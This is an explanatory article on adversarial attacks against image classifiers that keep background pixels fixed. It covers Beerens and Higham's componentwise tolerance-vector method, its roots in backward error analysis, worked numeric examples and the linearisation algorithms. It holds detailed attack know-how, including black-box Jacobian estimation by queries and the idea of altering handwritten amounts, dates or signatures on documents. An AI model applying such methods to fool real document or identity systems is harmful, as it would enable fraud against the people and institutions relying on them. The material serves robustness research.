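# Adversarial attacks on images that leave the background unchanged

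## Adversarial changes to images and why some pixels are held fixed

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, lists uses where such errors could have serious consequences, including number-plate recognition, passport control, document processing and the interpretation of medical scans. Most attack methods can alter any pixel in the image, but a smaller group leaves chosen pixels unchanged and alters only the rest.

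In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) compare two attacks on an image of a handwritten 7 that a small neural network labels correctly. Both attacks change the network's label to 8. DeepFool, an established algorithm that looks for the smallest overall change, produces an image that still looks like a 7 but has grey smears across what was blank paper. Beerens and Higham's own algorithm may change only the pixels containing ink, so the paper stays blank and the strokes turn slightly uneven. They liken this effect to a blotchy pen or inconsistent handwriting pressure.

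### Images, scores and sizes

The 7 comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have long used as a first test for image classifiers. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Every pixel is a whole number from 0 (background) to 255 (full ink). Some programs display the zeros as black and some as white, but the classifier receives the same numbers either way. Each digit was scaled to fit a 20 by 20 box and then centred in the larger frame, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels are blank in any image. The original scans were pure black and white, and the resizing produced the greys along the edges of the strokes. The greys therefore don't show how hard the writer pressed, which matters when comparing altered grey levels with real ink.

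Dividing by 255 turns the image into a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1. For MNIST, n is 784; a colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The classifier is a map F from these n numbers to c scores, one for each possible label, and it chooses the label with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so an attack can work on the scores directly. Beerens and Higham's main network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs, and it labels 97% of the test images correctly.

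Two quantities describe how close an image is to a wrong label. The margin is the score of the current label minus the score of a rival. For the 7, the margin against 8 is the score for "7" minus the score for "8", and once it falls below zero the network no longer answers "7". The Jacobian, A, is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels, with c rows and n columns. For an MNIST network it has 7,840 entries, each of which gives the rate at which one score changes as one pixel gets brighter. If Δx is the perturbation, meaning the change added to the image, then for small changes

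F(x + Δx) ≈ F(x) + AΔx.

The gradient of the margin is the current label's row of A minus the rival's row. It has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the margin rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter.

An attacker who wants a small perturbation also needs a way to measure its size. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The infinity-norm is the largest single change, so a limit on it caps the change in each pixel but not the number of pixels changed, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a digit gives an infinity-norm of 0.1 and a 2-norm of 2.8, while changing a single pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both.

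Bastounis and colleagues use a linear example to show why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε. The attacker lowers the margin most by moving every pixel by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The margin then falls by n times ε times the average size of the weights, where n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an ε of 0.01 and an average weight size of 1, it falls by 7.84. Under a limit on the 2-norm, the best change is proportional to the weights, so pixels with larger weights move further. Both methods change pixels all over the image, regardless of whether they show paper or ink.

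### What the attacker wants and knows

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an attack targeted if it succeeds only with one specified wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. An untargeted attack on the same picture succeeds with any label other than "cat". An untargeted attack is never harder than a targeted one, since the attacker can try every wrong label and keep the one that needs the smallest change. Beerens and Higham do this in their untargeted tests.

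Attacks also differ in what the attacker can find out. With white-box access, the attacker knows the inside of the model and can compute the Jacobian. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, sometimes with a cap on the number of queries. Beerens and Higham estimated the Jacobian from outputs alone by changing each pixel in turn by 0.001 and recording the change in the scores, which takes 785 queries for an MNIST image. Their attacks performed essentially as well as with exact derivatives. This method would fail against a system that returns only a label instead of scores, or that cuts off a user after a few hundred queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model and attack that, because the same perturbation often works on several classifiers.

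### DeepFool and projected gradient descent

DeepFool searches for the perturbation with the smallest 2-norm that changes the label. If the margin m against some rival were exactly linear, the images with zero margin would form a flat boundary, and the shortest way to it would run at right angles. The distance would be m/‖∇m‖₂, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin, and the step that covers it would be

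Δx = −(m / ‖∇m‖₂²) ∇m.

Because real margins are curved, the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it computes this distance for every rival label, steps to the nearest boundary and recomputes the derivatives there, repeating until the label changes. The image tends to land on the boundary itself, so the algorithm finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push it across. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that a few rounds are usually enough, though they do not guarantee that the result is the smallest possible perturbation. The method is ordinarily untargeted, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes.

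Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured far larger perturbations, relative to the image, for digits than for photographs. The perturbations averaged 11% and 20% of the image's 2-norm on two MNIST networks, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% on two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This helps explain why the smear around the 7 is easy to see, while a DeepFool attack on a photograph can go unnoticed.

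Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a fixed budget ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. It works on the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the true label. Each round takes a small step that raises the loss and then projects the result back into the permitted region around the original image:

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇J)).

Here J is the loss, α is the step length and Π is the projection. When the budget limits the infinity-norm, the projection clips each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to ε. The 2-norm version, which Beerens and Higham use for comparison, steps along the gradient itself and scales down the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds the budget. The attacker can also start from several random points and keep the best result. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the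 standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

Both algorithms follow derivatives wherever these are not zero, even in blank areas such as the corners of an MNIST image. In a fully connected network, the training update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If that pixel is zero in every training image, the weight keeps its random starting value, unless training also shrinks all weights. The network has then learned nothing about the pixel, but its scores still change when an attacker brightens it.

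### Two reasons to hold a pixel fixed

An attacker may leave a pixel alone because they cannot feasibly change it. For example, someone who wants to fool a face-recognition camera can choose a pair of spectacles but cannot repaint the wall behind them. An attacker may also leave a pixel alone for concealment, because somebody would notice a change there. Gilmer and colleagues draw much the same distinction between limits set by the attacker's tools or the need to carry out the attack on a physical object, and limits set by the presence of a human observer.

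An attack may leave pixels unchanged because the attacker can't alter them or because people would notice the changes, and often only one of these reasons applies. Bastounis and colleagues mention coloured spectacles, coin-sized stickers and printed sheets of A4 attached to clothing, all of them visible and all able to change a classifier's answer. The attacker controls only a small area but can change it in any way. With the handwritten 7, someone with a pen can mark the blank paper as easily as the strokes, and someone editing a scanned file can change any pixel. The attack leaves the background unchanged because grey speckle on clean paper looks wrong.

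Feasibility and concealment also require different evidence. To show that an attack is feasible, one lists what the attacker controls, which is usually a yes or no for each pixel. Concealment depends on who looks at the image, how closely, and what they expect to find. Leaving the background unchanged removes one kind of visible trace, but the altered strokes may still reveal the attack.

Concealment matters only if somebody is looking and would act on what they saw. Gilmer and colleagues criticize much of the research for assuming that attacks must be stealthy. In one of their counterexamples, a person illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade an automatic copyright filter. The attacker can crop or re-film the picture openly, because the viewers want the attacker to succeed and mind only if they can no longer follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies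 a set of restrictions for security reasons to give at least one realistic case that fits it. Beerens and Higham are thinking of altered postcodes, dates, signatures and sums of money. That case is stronger when a clerk or customer also reads the document than when only a machine processes it.

### Why a small norm secures neither

The 2-norm and the infinity-norm are poor guides to both questions because neither depends on the order of the entries of Δx. A change of 0.1 counts the same on blank paper as on a stroke, and the same on the wall as on the spectacles. A limit on either norm therefore cannot specify which parts of the image the attacker may change.

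When the aim is concealment, the norm also fails as a measure of what people see. A slight rotation of a picture is hard to notice, yet it changes nearly every pixel. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small colour images after slight shifts and rotations. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, and the 2-norm of the change was at least 15.83. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can alter what a person sees even though the norm of the change is small. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that the number of altered pixels matters to human observers, as well as the size of the largest alteration.

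Sharif and colleagues tested with 399 participants whether a small norm is enough to keep two images alike. Each participant saw one kind of image and chose among ten labels. The images were either unaltered, altered to mislead only a neural network, or altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. In the study of MNIST digits, a member of the team made this last set by hand in a photo editor, changing an average of about 35 pixels per image. The other two studies used CIFAR10, which contains thumbnail photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the share of labels that participants got right.

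| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Aimed at the network | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed, just under 5% on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm of 6 (CIFAR10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Infinity-norm of 0.1 (CIFAR10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The right-hand column shows changes that the limits permit, but not every attack within the limits looks like that. In the middle column, the researchers had steered both CIFAR10 attacks towards images that a standard measure of visual similarity rates as close to the original. Even so, the attacks under the infinity-norm limit cut people's accuracy from 91% to 79%. The test is lenient because it counts two images as alike if people give them the same label, even if they can see the changes. The smeared 7 would probably pass, since it still looks like a 7 despite the visible smearing in its background. A study of concealment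 would have to test whether viewers can tell an attacked image from an untouched one, as Sharif and colleagues say.

They also concede that a tighter limit might keep people from being fooled, but could stop attacks on the network from working. A small enough norm may therefore sometimes be enough for concealment, but it cannot ensure that an attack is feasible, because any limit above zero still allows some change to pixels the attacker cannot alter. Those pixels need a separate limit of zero.

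## The tolerance vector and what it allows

Beerens and Higham give each pixel its own limit through a tolerance vector f, a list of non-negative numbers with one entry per pixel. The attacker may change pixel i by at most ε times f_i:

|Δx_i| ≤ ε f_i for every pixel i.

This rule is the componentwise constraint. The tolerance vector f sets how much each pixel may change relative to the others, and ε scales all of these limits together. A pixel with a tolerance of zero cannot change at any ε. The support of f is the set of pixels with a positive tolerance.

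The attack then becomes a minimisation problem. Let ŷ be the list of scores that the attacker wants from the classifier. The attacker looks for the smallest possible scale:

minimise ε subject to F(x + Δx) = ŷ and |Δx_i| ≤ ε f_i for every i.

Attackers seldom care about exact scores. They can use any list of scores ŷ in which an acceptable label scores highest, so they search over all such lists as well as over Δx.

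Doubling every entry of f halves the smallest ε and leaves the best perturbation unchanged, so a value of ε means little without f. Depending on the tolerance vector, an ε of 0.1 can mean a tenth of the whole range from paper to ink or a tenth of the ink already in a pixel.

### The origin in backward error

The constraint comes from numerical analysis, which studies the errors computers make when they calculate with rounded numbers. Suppose a program solves the linear equations Kz = b and returns a slightly wrong answer ẑ. The backward error is the size of the smallest change to K and b that would make ẑ exactly right. If it is no larger than the uncertainty in the data, there is no reason to reject ẑ, because it may be the exact solution of the true problem.

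Desmond Higham, later a co-author of *Adversarial Ink*, worked on this question with Nicholas Higham three decades earlier. Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, describe two ways of measuring the change. The normwise backward error measures all the changes together with a norm. The componentwise backward error is the smallest ε for which changes within the limits

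|ΔK| ≤ εE and |Δb| ≤ εf

make ẑ exact, where E and f hold one tolerance for each entry of K and b. Higham and Higham trace this version to a 1964 article by Oettli and Prager, who also found a formula for it. With r = b − Kẑ, the amount by which ẑ misses the equations, the componentwise backward error is the largest value of |r_i| / (E|ẑ| + f)_i over all the equations.

The equations 1000z₁ = 1000 and 0.001z₂ = 0.001, whose solution is (1, 1), show how far the two measures can differ. If a program returns (1, 2) instead, the backward error in the infinity-norm, relative to the size of the data, is only about one part in three million, because a change of less than 0.001 is negligible beside entries of 1000. With each entry's own size as its tolerance, the backward error is one third. Making the answer exact requires lowering the second coefficient by a third, to 0.00067, and raising the right-hand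 side of that equation by a third, to 0.00133. The users' guide to LAPACK, a library of linear-algebra routines, also warns that a small normwise error may still correspond to very large relative changes in tiny entries.

According to Higham and Higham, the most common choice is to set each entry's tolerance to its own size. This also keeps every zero at zero, because each entry can change only in proportion to its size. That matters to numerical analysts because a zero in K often means that two quantities are unconnected, and replacing it with a small number would change the problem. Zeros play the same role in an image of a digit, where they represent blank paper.

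Beerens and Higham ask the same question about classifiers, with the image x in place of the data and the wrong scores ŷ in place of the inexact answer. Beuzeville and colleagues had already built attacks from the normwise backward error in 2021, and Beerens and Higham replaced the norm with tolerances. A small backward error is reassuring to someone who has solved a set of equations, but for a classifier it means that an image very close to the original gets the wrong label.

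### Ones, masks and relative tolerances

If f_i = 1 for every pixel, the constraint is an ordinary limit on the infinity-norm, so it allows blank paper to change as much as ink.

If f contains only zeros and ones, it is a mask. Each pixel where f is 1 can change by up to ε, and the rest stay fixed. The scale ε still measures a change in grey level, so one can compare it directly with the ε used when f is 1 everywhere.

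Beerens and Higham's default is f = |x|, which is the same as f = x when no pixel value is negative. Here ε is the largest proportion by which a pixel's value may change. With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.8 may end between 0.72 and 0.88, a pixel at 0.2 may end between 0.18 and 0.22, and a pixel at 0 cannot change. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) instead derives tolerances from how much the colours vary around each pixel.

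Masks are the most common of these choices outside Beerens and Higham's work, though the notation varies. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, write the attacker's problem as

minimise μ(δ) subject to F(x + δ) ∈ T and δ · M = 0.

In their notation, F returns a label instead of scores, δ is the perturbation, μ is any measure of its size, and T is the set of labels that the attacker accepts. The mask M has a 1 where the attacker may not change the image, the reverse of the convention for f, so f = 1 − M. δ · M must be a pixel-by-pixel product, since Dreossi and colleagues explain that the change to each fixed pixel must be zero. An ordinary dot product would only require these changes to add up to zero. They give the example of using M to confine an attack to the glasses in a picture of a person.

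Recent work uses masks that follow the same convention as f. *XSPA* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which take both images and text. Its mask has ones in a band along each diagonal of the image, forming an X, and the attack limits all changes there to a single ε. *CertMask* (2025) describes a defence against an attacker who can replace a rectangle of known size with any content. Its formula takes the pixels inside the rectangle from the attacker's content and all others from x. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, this is a mask with ε = 1, because no pixel value can change by more than 1.

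In a colour image, f has one entry for each of a pixel's three colour values. A mask normally gives all three the same entry, but with f = x they can differ. For example, a pure red pixel, with values (1, 0, 0), can become a darker red but cannot gain any green or blue.

### Measuring each pixel in units of its tolerance

The absolute values in the constraint are awkward to handle, and Higham and Higham removed them with a change of variables that Beerens and Higham reuse. Let D = diag(f), the matrix with the entries of f along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and write

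Δx = Dv, or Δx_i = f_i v_i for each pixel.

The number v_i is the change to pixel i in units of that pixel's tolerance. For example, a pixel with a tolerance of 0.8 and v_i = −0.5 changes by −0.4.

Wherever f_i is positive, the condition |Δx_i| ≤ ε f_i becomes |v_i| ≤ ε. Wherever f_i is zero, Δx_i is zero for any v_i, so one can set v_i to zero. The smallest ε that covers a given v is therefore its largest entry in absolute value, ‖v‖∞, and the problem becomes

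minimise ‖v‖∞ subject to F(x + Dv) = ŷ.

The constraint on individual pixels is now an ordinary infinity-norm. Replacing F by its linear approximation turns the condition on the scores into ADv = ŷ − y, where y = F(x) is the list of current scores. Multiplying the Jacobian A by D scales each pixel's column of derivatives by that pixel's tolerance, so the columns of the fixed pixels become zero. A program that minimises the infinity-norm can then solve the new problem with AD in place of A.

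With only one rival label to beat, no program is necessary. Let a be the margin of the current label over the rival, and let w be the gradient of that margin. After the change, the linearised margin is

a + Σ w_i f_i v_i,

and the attacker has to bring it down to zero. As in an unrestricted attack on a linear margin, the sum falls furthest if every v_i equals ε or −ε, with the sign opposite to that of w_i. Setting that fall, ε Σ f_i|w_i|, equal to a gives

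ε = a / Σ f_i|w_i|.

In this solution, every pixel in the support moves to its limit unless its w_i is zero. Beerens and Higham found such changes conspicuous, so they also minimise the 2-norm of Dv, which is the 2-norm of the perturbation itself. The solution for one margin follows from a result that Bastounis and colleagues prove for a whole family of norms. Write w_S for the entries of w on the support S. The smallest perturbation has size

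‖Δx‖₂ = a / ‖w_S‖₂,

with Δx_i = −a w_i / ‖w_S‖₂² on the support and zero elsewhere. This is DeepFool's step with the fixed pixels left out.

This second formula depends on the tolerances only through which of them are zero. Any perturbation on the support has the form Dv for some v, so the attacker can reach the same images with f = x as with a mask on the ink. Beerens and Higham introduce their approach by saying that each pixel may change by a small percentage of its value, but their 2-norm version does not enforce this. It can turn a faint pixel dark if that lowers the margin with the smallest perturbation.

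### A worked example with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, x = (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0), where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink, so one pixel is dark, one is grey and two are blank. Let the margin be a = 0.3 and its gradient w = (0.5, −0.4, −1.0, −0.6). The margin falls if the dark pixel loses ink or if any of the others gains ink. The blank pixel with a gradient of −1.0 has the largest effect.

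With f = 1, the sum Σ f_i|w_i| is 0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.5, so ε = 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12. With the mask on the two inked pixels, the sum falls to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and ε rises to 0.333. With f = x, the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so ε = 0.5. For the 2-norm, the attacker divides 0.3 by √1.77 if all four pixels may change and by √0.41 under the mask.

| Rule | Size | Change to each pixel | Resulting image |
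|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | ε = 0.12 | −0.12, +0.12, +0.12, +0.12 | 0.68, 0.62, 0.12, 0.12 |
| Mask on the inked pixels | ε = 0.333 | −0.333, +0.333, 0, 0 | 0.467, 0.833, 0, 0 |
| f = x | ε = 0.5 | −0.4, +0.25, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.75, 0, 0 |
| Smallest 2-norm, any pixel | 2-norm 0.225 | −0.085, +0.068, +0.169, +0.102 | 0.715, 0.568, 0.169, 0.102 |
| Smallest 2-norm, mask on the inked pixels | 2-norm 0.469 | −0.366, +0.293, 0, 0 | 0.434, 0.793, 0, 0 |

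All five changes bring the linearised margin to exactly zero, a tie between the two labels, and a slightly larger change breaks it.

Keeping the paper blank more than doubles the 2-norm of the change, because the two blank pixels had the steepest and second-steepest gradients. This example doesn't show how the increase depends on the number of pixels in a real image. The ε values of 0.333 for the mask and 0.5 for f = x can't be compared directly, because the first is an amount of grey and the second is a proportion. The two perturbations have almost the same 2-norm, about 0.47, but under f = x the dark pixel changes more than under the mask and the grey pixel changes less.

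### How the file stores blank paper

f = |x| protects the background only if the file stores it as exactly zero. MNIST does, and so do some signature systems. *Signature Forgery Detection* (2025), for example, describes a procedure that converts each scan to zeros for background and ones for ink. Other collections reverse these values. *PromitoLipi* (Satter, Masrur and Ahsan, 2026) presents 9,830 images of handwritten Bangla in which text is 0 and background is 255. On these images, f = |x| would prevent any change to the ink and let the attacker change all of the paper. After division by 255, f should be 1 − x, so that the tolerance again equals the amount of ink.

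Some systems keep shades of grey in the strokes but make the background white. *Multiscale Feature Learning Using Co-Tuplet Loss for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2023) sets every background pixel to 255, keeps the greys of the signature and later rescales all values to between 0 and 1, so f = 1 − x again leaves the background fixed. Setting the background to 255 would also erase any faint smear that the software took for background, so an attacker who submits the original scan may have little to gain from altering the paper.

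One formula may not suit a whole collection. *Image Pre-processing on NumtaDB for Bengali Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2020) reports that some images in a set of Bengali digits are black on white and others white on black. To make them consistent, it splits the pixels of each image at a value of 127, treats the larger group as background and sets it to 0. An attacker who works on the images before this step has to choose f for each one.

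The background of a photographed page is harder to protect because it has no single value. Satter and colleagues also collected 80 handwritten pages on white, black, blue, red, yellow and orange paper. They captured the pages with scanners and phone cameras and left in the shadows and sometimes parts of a tabletop or floor. If the paper had one known value p throughout, f = |x − p| would protect it. With shadows and texture, that formula gives most of the page small positive tolerances, so the attack could spread a faint pattern across it. To avoid this, the attacker needs a mask from a method that separates ink from paper. Beerens and Higham suggest using object recognition to find the background in complex images. Errors in the mask carry over to the constraint, so if the method mistakes a patch of shadow for ink, the attack can change that patch.

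Programs can also shift the values after they read the file. An official attack tutorial from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, subtracts 0.1307 from every MNIST pixel and divides by 0.3081 before passing the image to the network. A blank pixel becomes −0.42 and a pixel of full ink becomes 2.82. Computing f = |x| from these values gives blank pixels a tolerance of 0.42, about 15% of the tolerance for full ink, and gives a light grey near 0.13 on the original scale almost none.

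Scaling the pixel values doesn't affect a relative tolerance, but shifting them does. Multiplying all the pixels by 255 multiplies the permitted changes by 255, and ε stays the same. Higham and Higham list a similar insensitivity to scaling as an advantage of the relative backward error for linear equations. Inverting an image or subtracting its mean changes which shade is represented by zero, and therefore which pixels are protected. The simple fix is to compute f from values in which blank paper is zero and to treat the shift as the first step of the classifier F.

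### The range from 0 to 1

Changed pixels must still have valid values, so the attacker must also satisfy 0 ≤ x_i + Δx_i ≤ 1. The closed-form sizes ignore this constraint. They are correct when every changed pixel stays in range, as in all five rows of the table, and too small otherwise.

Suppose the grey pixel in the example had been 0.9 instead of 0.5. Under the mask, the formula still gives ε = 0.333, but the pixel can now gain only 0.1 before it reaches full ink, which lowers the margin by 0.04. The dark pixel must lose 0.52 to lower the margin by the remaining 0.26, so the true ε is 0.52.

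Beerens and Higham say that their 2-norm version can only remove ink, whereas a normwise attack can also add ink to the background. The range of pixel values makes the first claim true of pixels already at full ink, and hence of purely black-and-white images. But MNIST strokes also have grey edges, and an attack can darken a grey pixel as well as lighten it. In the example, the pixel at 0.5 gains ink under every rule. Under f = x with ε = 1, a faint edge pixel at 0.1 can reach at most 0.2, so the stroke barely thickens. Under a mask or a 2-norm limit, the same pixel can reach 1, so the stroke can grow outwards as far as its grey edge, but not onto the blank background.

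### When no permitted change works

A targeted attack may have no solution at any ε. In the simplest case, every derivative on the support is zero, so Σ f_i|w_i| is also zero and no change to the permitted pixels moves the linearised margin. Attacks can also fail because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. In the four-pixel example, one inked pixel can fall from 0.8 to 0 and the other can rise from 0.5 to 1, which lowers the margin by at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. An attack that leaves the blank pixels fixed therefore cannot overcome a linear margin above 0.6. If the blank pixels could change as well, the limit would be 2.2.

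A target label also has to score higher than every other label at once, and these conditions can conflict. Suppose only one pixel may change and its value is 0.5. The target overtakes the current label only if the pixel rises by at least 0.3, but a third label overtakes the target once the pixel rises by more than 0.2, so no value of the pixel produces the target. An untargeted attack still succeeds, because at a rise of 0.3 the third label is ahead of the current one.

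Higham and Higham met the same difficulty with linear equations. Each zero tolerance fixes one quantity, and if too few adjustable quantities remain, there may be no way to make the answer exact, in which case they treat the backward error as infinite. If an attacker wants exact scores, the linearised problem has one equation per label, or ten for MNIST, so a solution for every possible ŷ requires at least ten pixels in the support. Attackers usually need only the target label to have the highest score, which can be possible with fewer pixels.

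Beerens and Higham compute a direction for the perturbation and try multiples of it until the target label appears. They record a failure if the label has not appeared by the time the perturbation's 2-norm, measured before they cut off out-of-range values, equals the image's 2-norm. A failure does not prove that no attack exists, because another direction might have worked.

Under f = x, an untargeted attack with ε ≤ 1 exists whenever the classifier's label for a blank image differs from the current label. At ε = 1 every pixel may fall by its full value, so Δx = −x satisfies the constraint and erases the digit. The attacker can find such an attack without derivatives by fading all the ink evenly until the label changes. The faded proportion is an upper bound on the smallest sufficient ε. A targeted attack towards the blank image's label has the same guarantee.

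The guarantee does not cover images that share the blank image's label, but they may still be open to attack. In the four-pixel example, erasing both inked pixels lowers the linear margin from 0.3 to 0.1, so the blank image keeps the original label. But the attack with f = x succeeds at ε = 0.5 because it lightens one pixel and darkens the other.

An attack with ε close to 1 is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier, because it can erase the whole digit, and a person might not recognise the result either. The constraint ensures that the background stays blank, but only a small ε or inspecting the altered image can establish that the digit is still legible.

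## Computing the smallest allowed change by linearisation

The formulas for a single linear margin give the smallest change in one step, but a digit classifier has nine rival labels and its margins are nonlinear, so Beerens and Higham compute their attacks numerically. All four of their algorithms replace the network with its linear approximation, find the smallest change that would produce the target label if the approximation were exact, and test that change on the real network. Algorithms 1 and 2 come from *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, by Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021). Algorithms 3 and 4 add the tolerance vector, with Δx = Dv as before.

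| Algorithm | Quantity it minimises | Times it linearises | Pixels it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-norm of Δx | Once | All |
| 2 | 2-norm of Δx | About 30 | All |
| 3 | Largest entry of v in absolute value | About 30 | The support |
| 4 | 2-norm of Dv | About 30 | The support |

### Algorithm 1: one linear step

Algorithm 1 computes the Jacobian A at the original image. If the attacker wants a particular list of scores ŷ, the perturbation must satisfy AΔx = ŷ − y. For an MNIST network that is ten equations in 784 unknowns, so many perturbations satisfy them. The one with the smallest 2-norm is

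Δx = A†(ŷ − y),

where A† is the pseudoinverse of A. When the ten rows of A are independent, A† equals Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, so the only matrix to invert is 10 by 10.

The attacker can use any list of scores in which the target label comes first, so the algorithm treats ŷ as unknown too and minimises ‖A†(ŷ − y)‖₂ over all lists in which no score exceeds the target's. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints and only ten unknowns, which standard software solves.

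The computation has to consider all the labels together, as a small example shows. Suppose three labels have scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9, and each of three pixels raises only its own label's score, at a rate of 1. The target is the second label. The smallest change that makes it tie with the first lowers the first pixel by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, with a 2-norm of 0.283. Both labels then score 0.8, but the third still has the highest score, 0.9. Algorithm 1 brings all three scores to 0.833 by changing the pixels by −0.167, +0.233 and −0.067, with a 2-norm of 0.294.

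An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any other label overtakes the current one, so it can use DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) also uses this estimate. For a targeted attack, the distance to the target label's boundary is only a lower bound on the linearised distance.

*JMA* (2024), a later targeted attack, also starts by finding the best perturbation for reaching a given point in the output space under a linear assumption. Its full name is Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, and the same kind of distance appears in Algorithm 1. The squared size of the perturbation that reaches ŷ is (ŷ − y)ᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(ŷ − y), which has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance. This distance weights directions differently, so a score change counts as shorter if smaller pixel changes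 can produce it.

The pseudoinverse solution A†(ŷ − y) leaves out any part of ŷ − y that no perturbation can produce, so Algorithm 1 may choose a list of scores that seems to need only a small perturbation but is impossible to reach. This can happen if the network returns probabilities, which always add up to 1, or if the attacker applies the algorithm to fewer permitted pixels than there are labels. The other three algorithms avoid this problem by keeping the equations as explicit conditions.

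### The line search

The linear solution ends at a tie between the target and at least one other label, and the real network may require a slightly larger or smaller change. All four algorithms therefore finish with a line search over closely spaced multiples sΔx. They clip x + sΔx to [0, 1] before each test and keep the smallest s that produces the target label.

Each test takes one query and no derivatives. Trying many multiples in order is safer than repeatedly halving an interval, because the target label may appear at one multiple and be replaced by another label at a larger one. Beerens and Higham's printed formula tests the clipped image but returns the unclipped one, so an attacker has to clip again before submitting it. Scaling and clipping leave a protected background unchanged, because a zero change stays zero at every s and an unchanged pixel is already in range.

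### Algorithm 2: small steps with fresh derivatives

Algorithm 2 repeats the linearisation as the image moves. Write x_new for the current image x + Δx and y_new for its scores. In each round the algorithm recomputes A at x_new and looks for a further change δx and a list of scores ŷ:

minimise ‖Δx + δx‖₂ subject to ŷ = y_new + Aδx and 0 ≤ x_new + δx ≤ 1,

with the target's score again at least as high as every other. It then adds only a fraction α of the solution, so that Δx becomes Δx + αδx. Beerens and Higham use α = 0.1.

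The objective measures the whole perturbation from the original image, so a later round can change a pixel back if changing it turns out not to help. DeepFool, by contrast, takes the shortest step from the current image and adds it to the earlier steps, so the total perturbation may be larger than necessary.

Beerens and Higham plotted the size of the attack after every round for one image, found similar curves for others, and judged that about 30 rounds gave the best performance. A similar number would suit a linear network, where every round would aim at the same best perturbation and cover a tenth of the remaining distance. After k rounds the attack would have covered 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the way, which is 65% after 10 rounds, 88% after 20 and 96% after 30. The line search would then cover the remaining 4% by multiplying the perturbation by about 1.04.

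In the abstract of *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, Beuzeville and colleagues describe their attacks as optimal by construction, and therefore smaller in norm than those of existing gradient-based methods. The closed formula is optimal for the linear approximation but not for the real networks in these tests, where Beerens and Higham found that repeating the linearisation gave significantly smaller perturbations than the first step alone.

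### Algorithm 3: the smallest scale

Algorithm 3 minimises ε, the common scale of the componentwise constraint, which equals the largest entry of v in absolute value. It has the same rounds as Algorithm 2 but works with v and a further change δv. Since a largest entry is awkward for a least-squares program, Beerens and Higham introduce one extra number u as a ceiling on all the entries and minimise that:

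minimise |u| subject to −u ≤ v_i + δv_i ≤ u for every pixel i.

At the solution, u is the ε that the round is aiming for. Three further conditions apply:

- The predicted scores are ŷ = y_new + ADδv.
- No entry of ŷ exceeds the target's.
- Every pixel stays in range after the step: 0 ≤ x_new + αDδv ≤ 1.

For MNIST, the 795 unknowns are u, the ten scores, and the 784 entries of δv. An attacker can drop the entries for fixed pixels, since they have no effect on the image. At least 384 pixels of an MNIST digit are blank, so at most 411 unknowns remain.

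After solving the problem, the algorithm replaces v by v + αδv, sets Δx = Dv and x_new = x + Δx, and computes new derivatives. It runs the line search after the last round.

The range condition is looser than in Algorithm 2, because only the tenth of the step that the algorithm actually takes has to stay in range. In the four-pixel example with a mask on the ink and the grey pixel at 0.9, the dark pixel has to fall by 0.52 because the grey one has so little room. In its first round, Algorithm 3 computes a change of 0.333 for both pixels, which would take the grey pixel to 1.233. It accepts this change because a tenth of it stays in range. After four rounds the grey pixel reaches full ink, and from then on the algorithm computes the full 0.52 for the dark pixel. It therefore corrects its initial error if enough rounds remain.

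The printed listing of Algorithm 3 differs from the text. In the text, α is applied only in the update of v, and the new image is x_new = x + Δx. The listing applies α again in the lines after that update, where it sets the new image to x + αΔx. With α = 0.1, a program that followed the listing would compute its derivatives at an image that contains only a tenth of the perturbation found so far.

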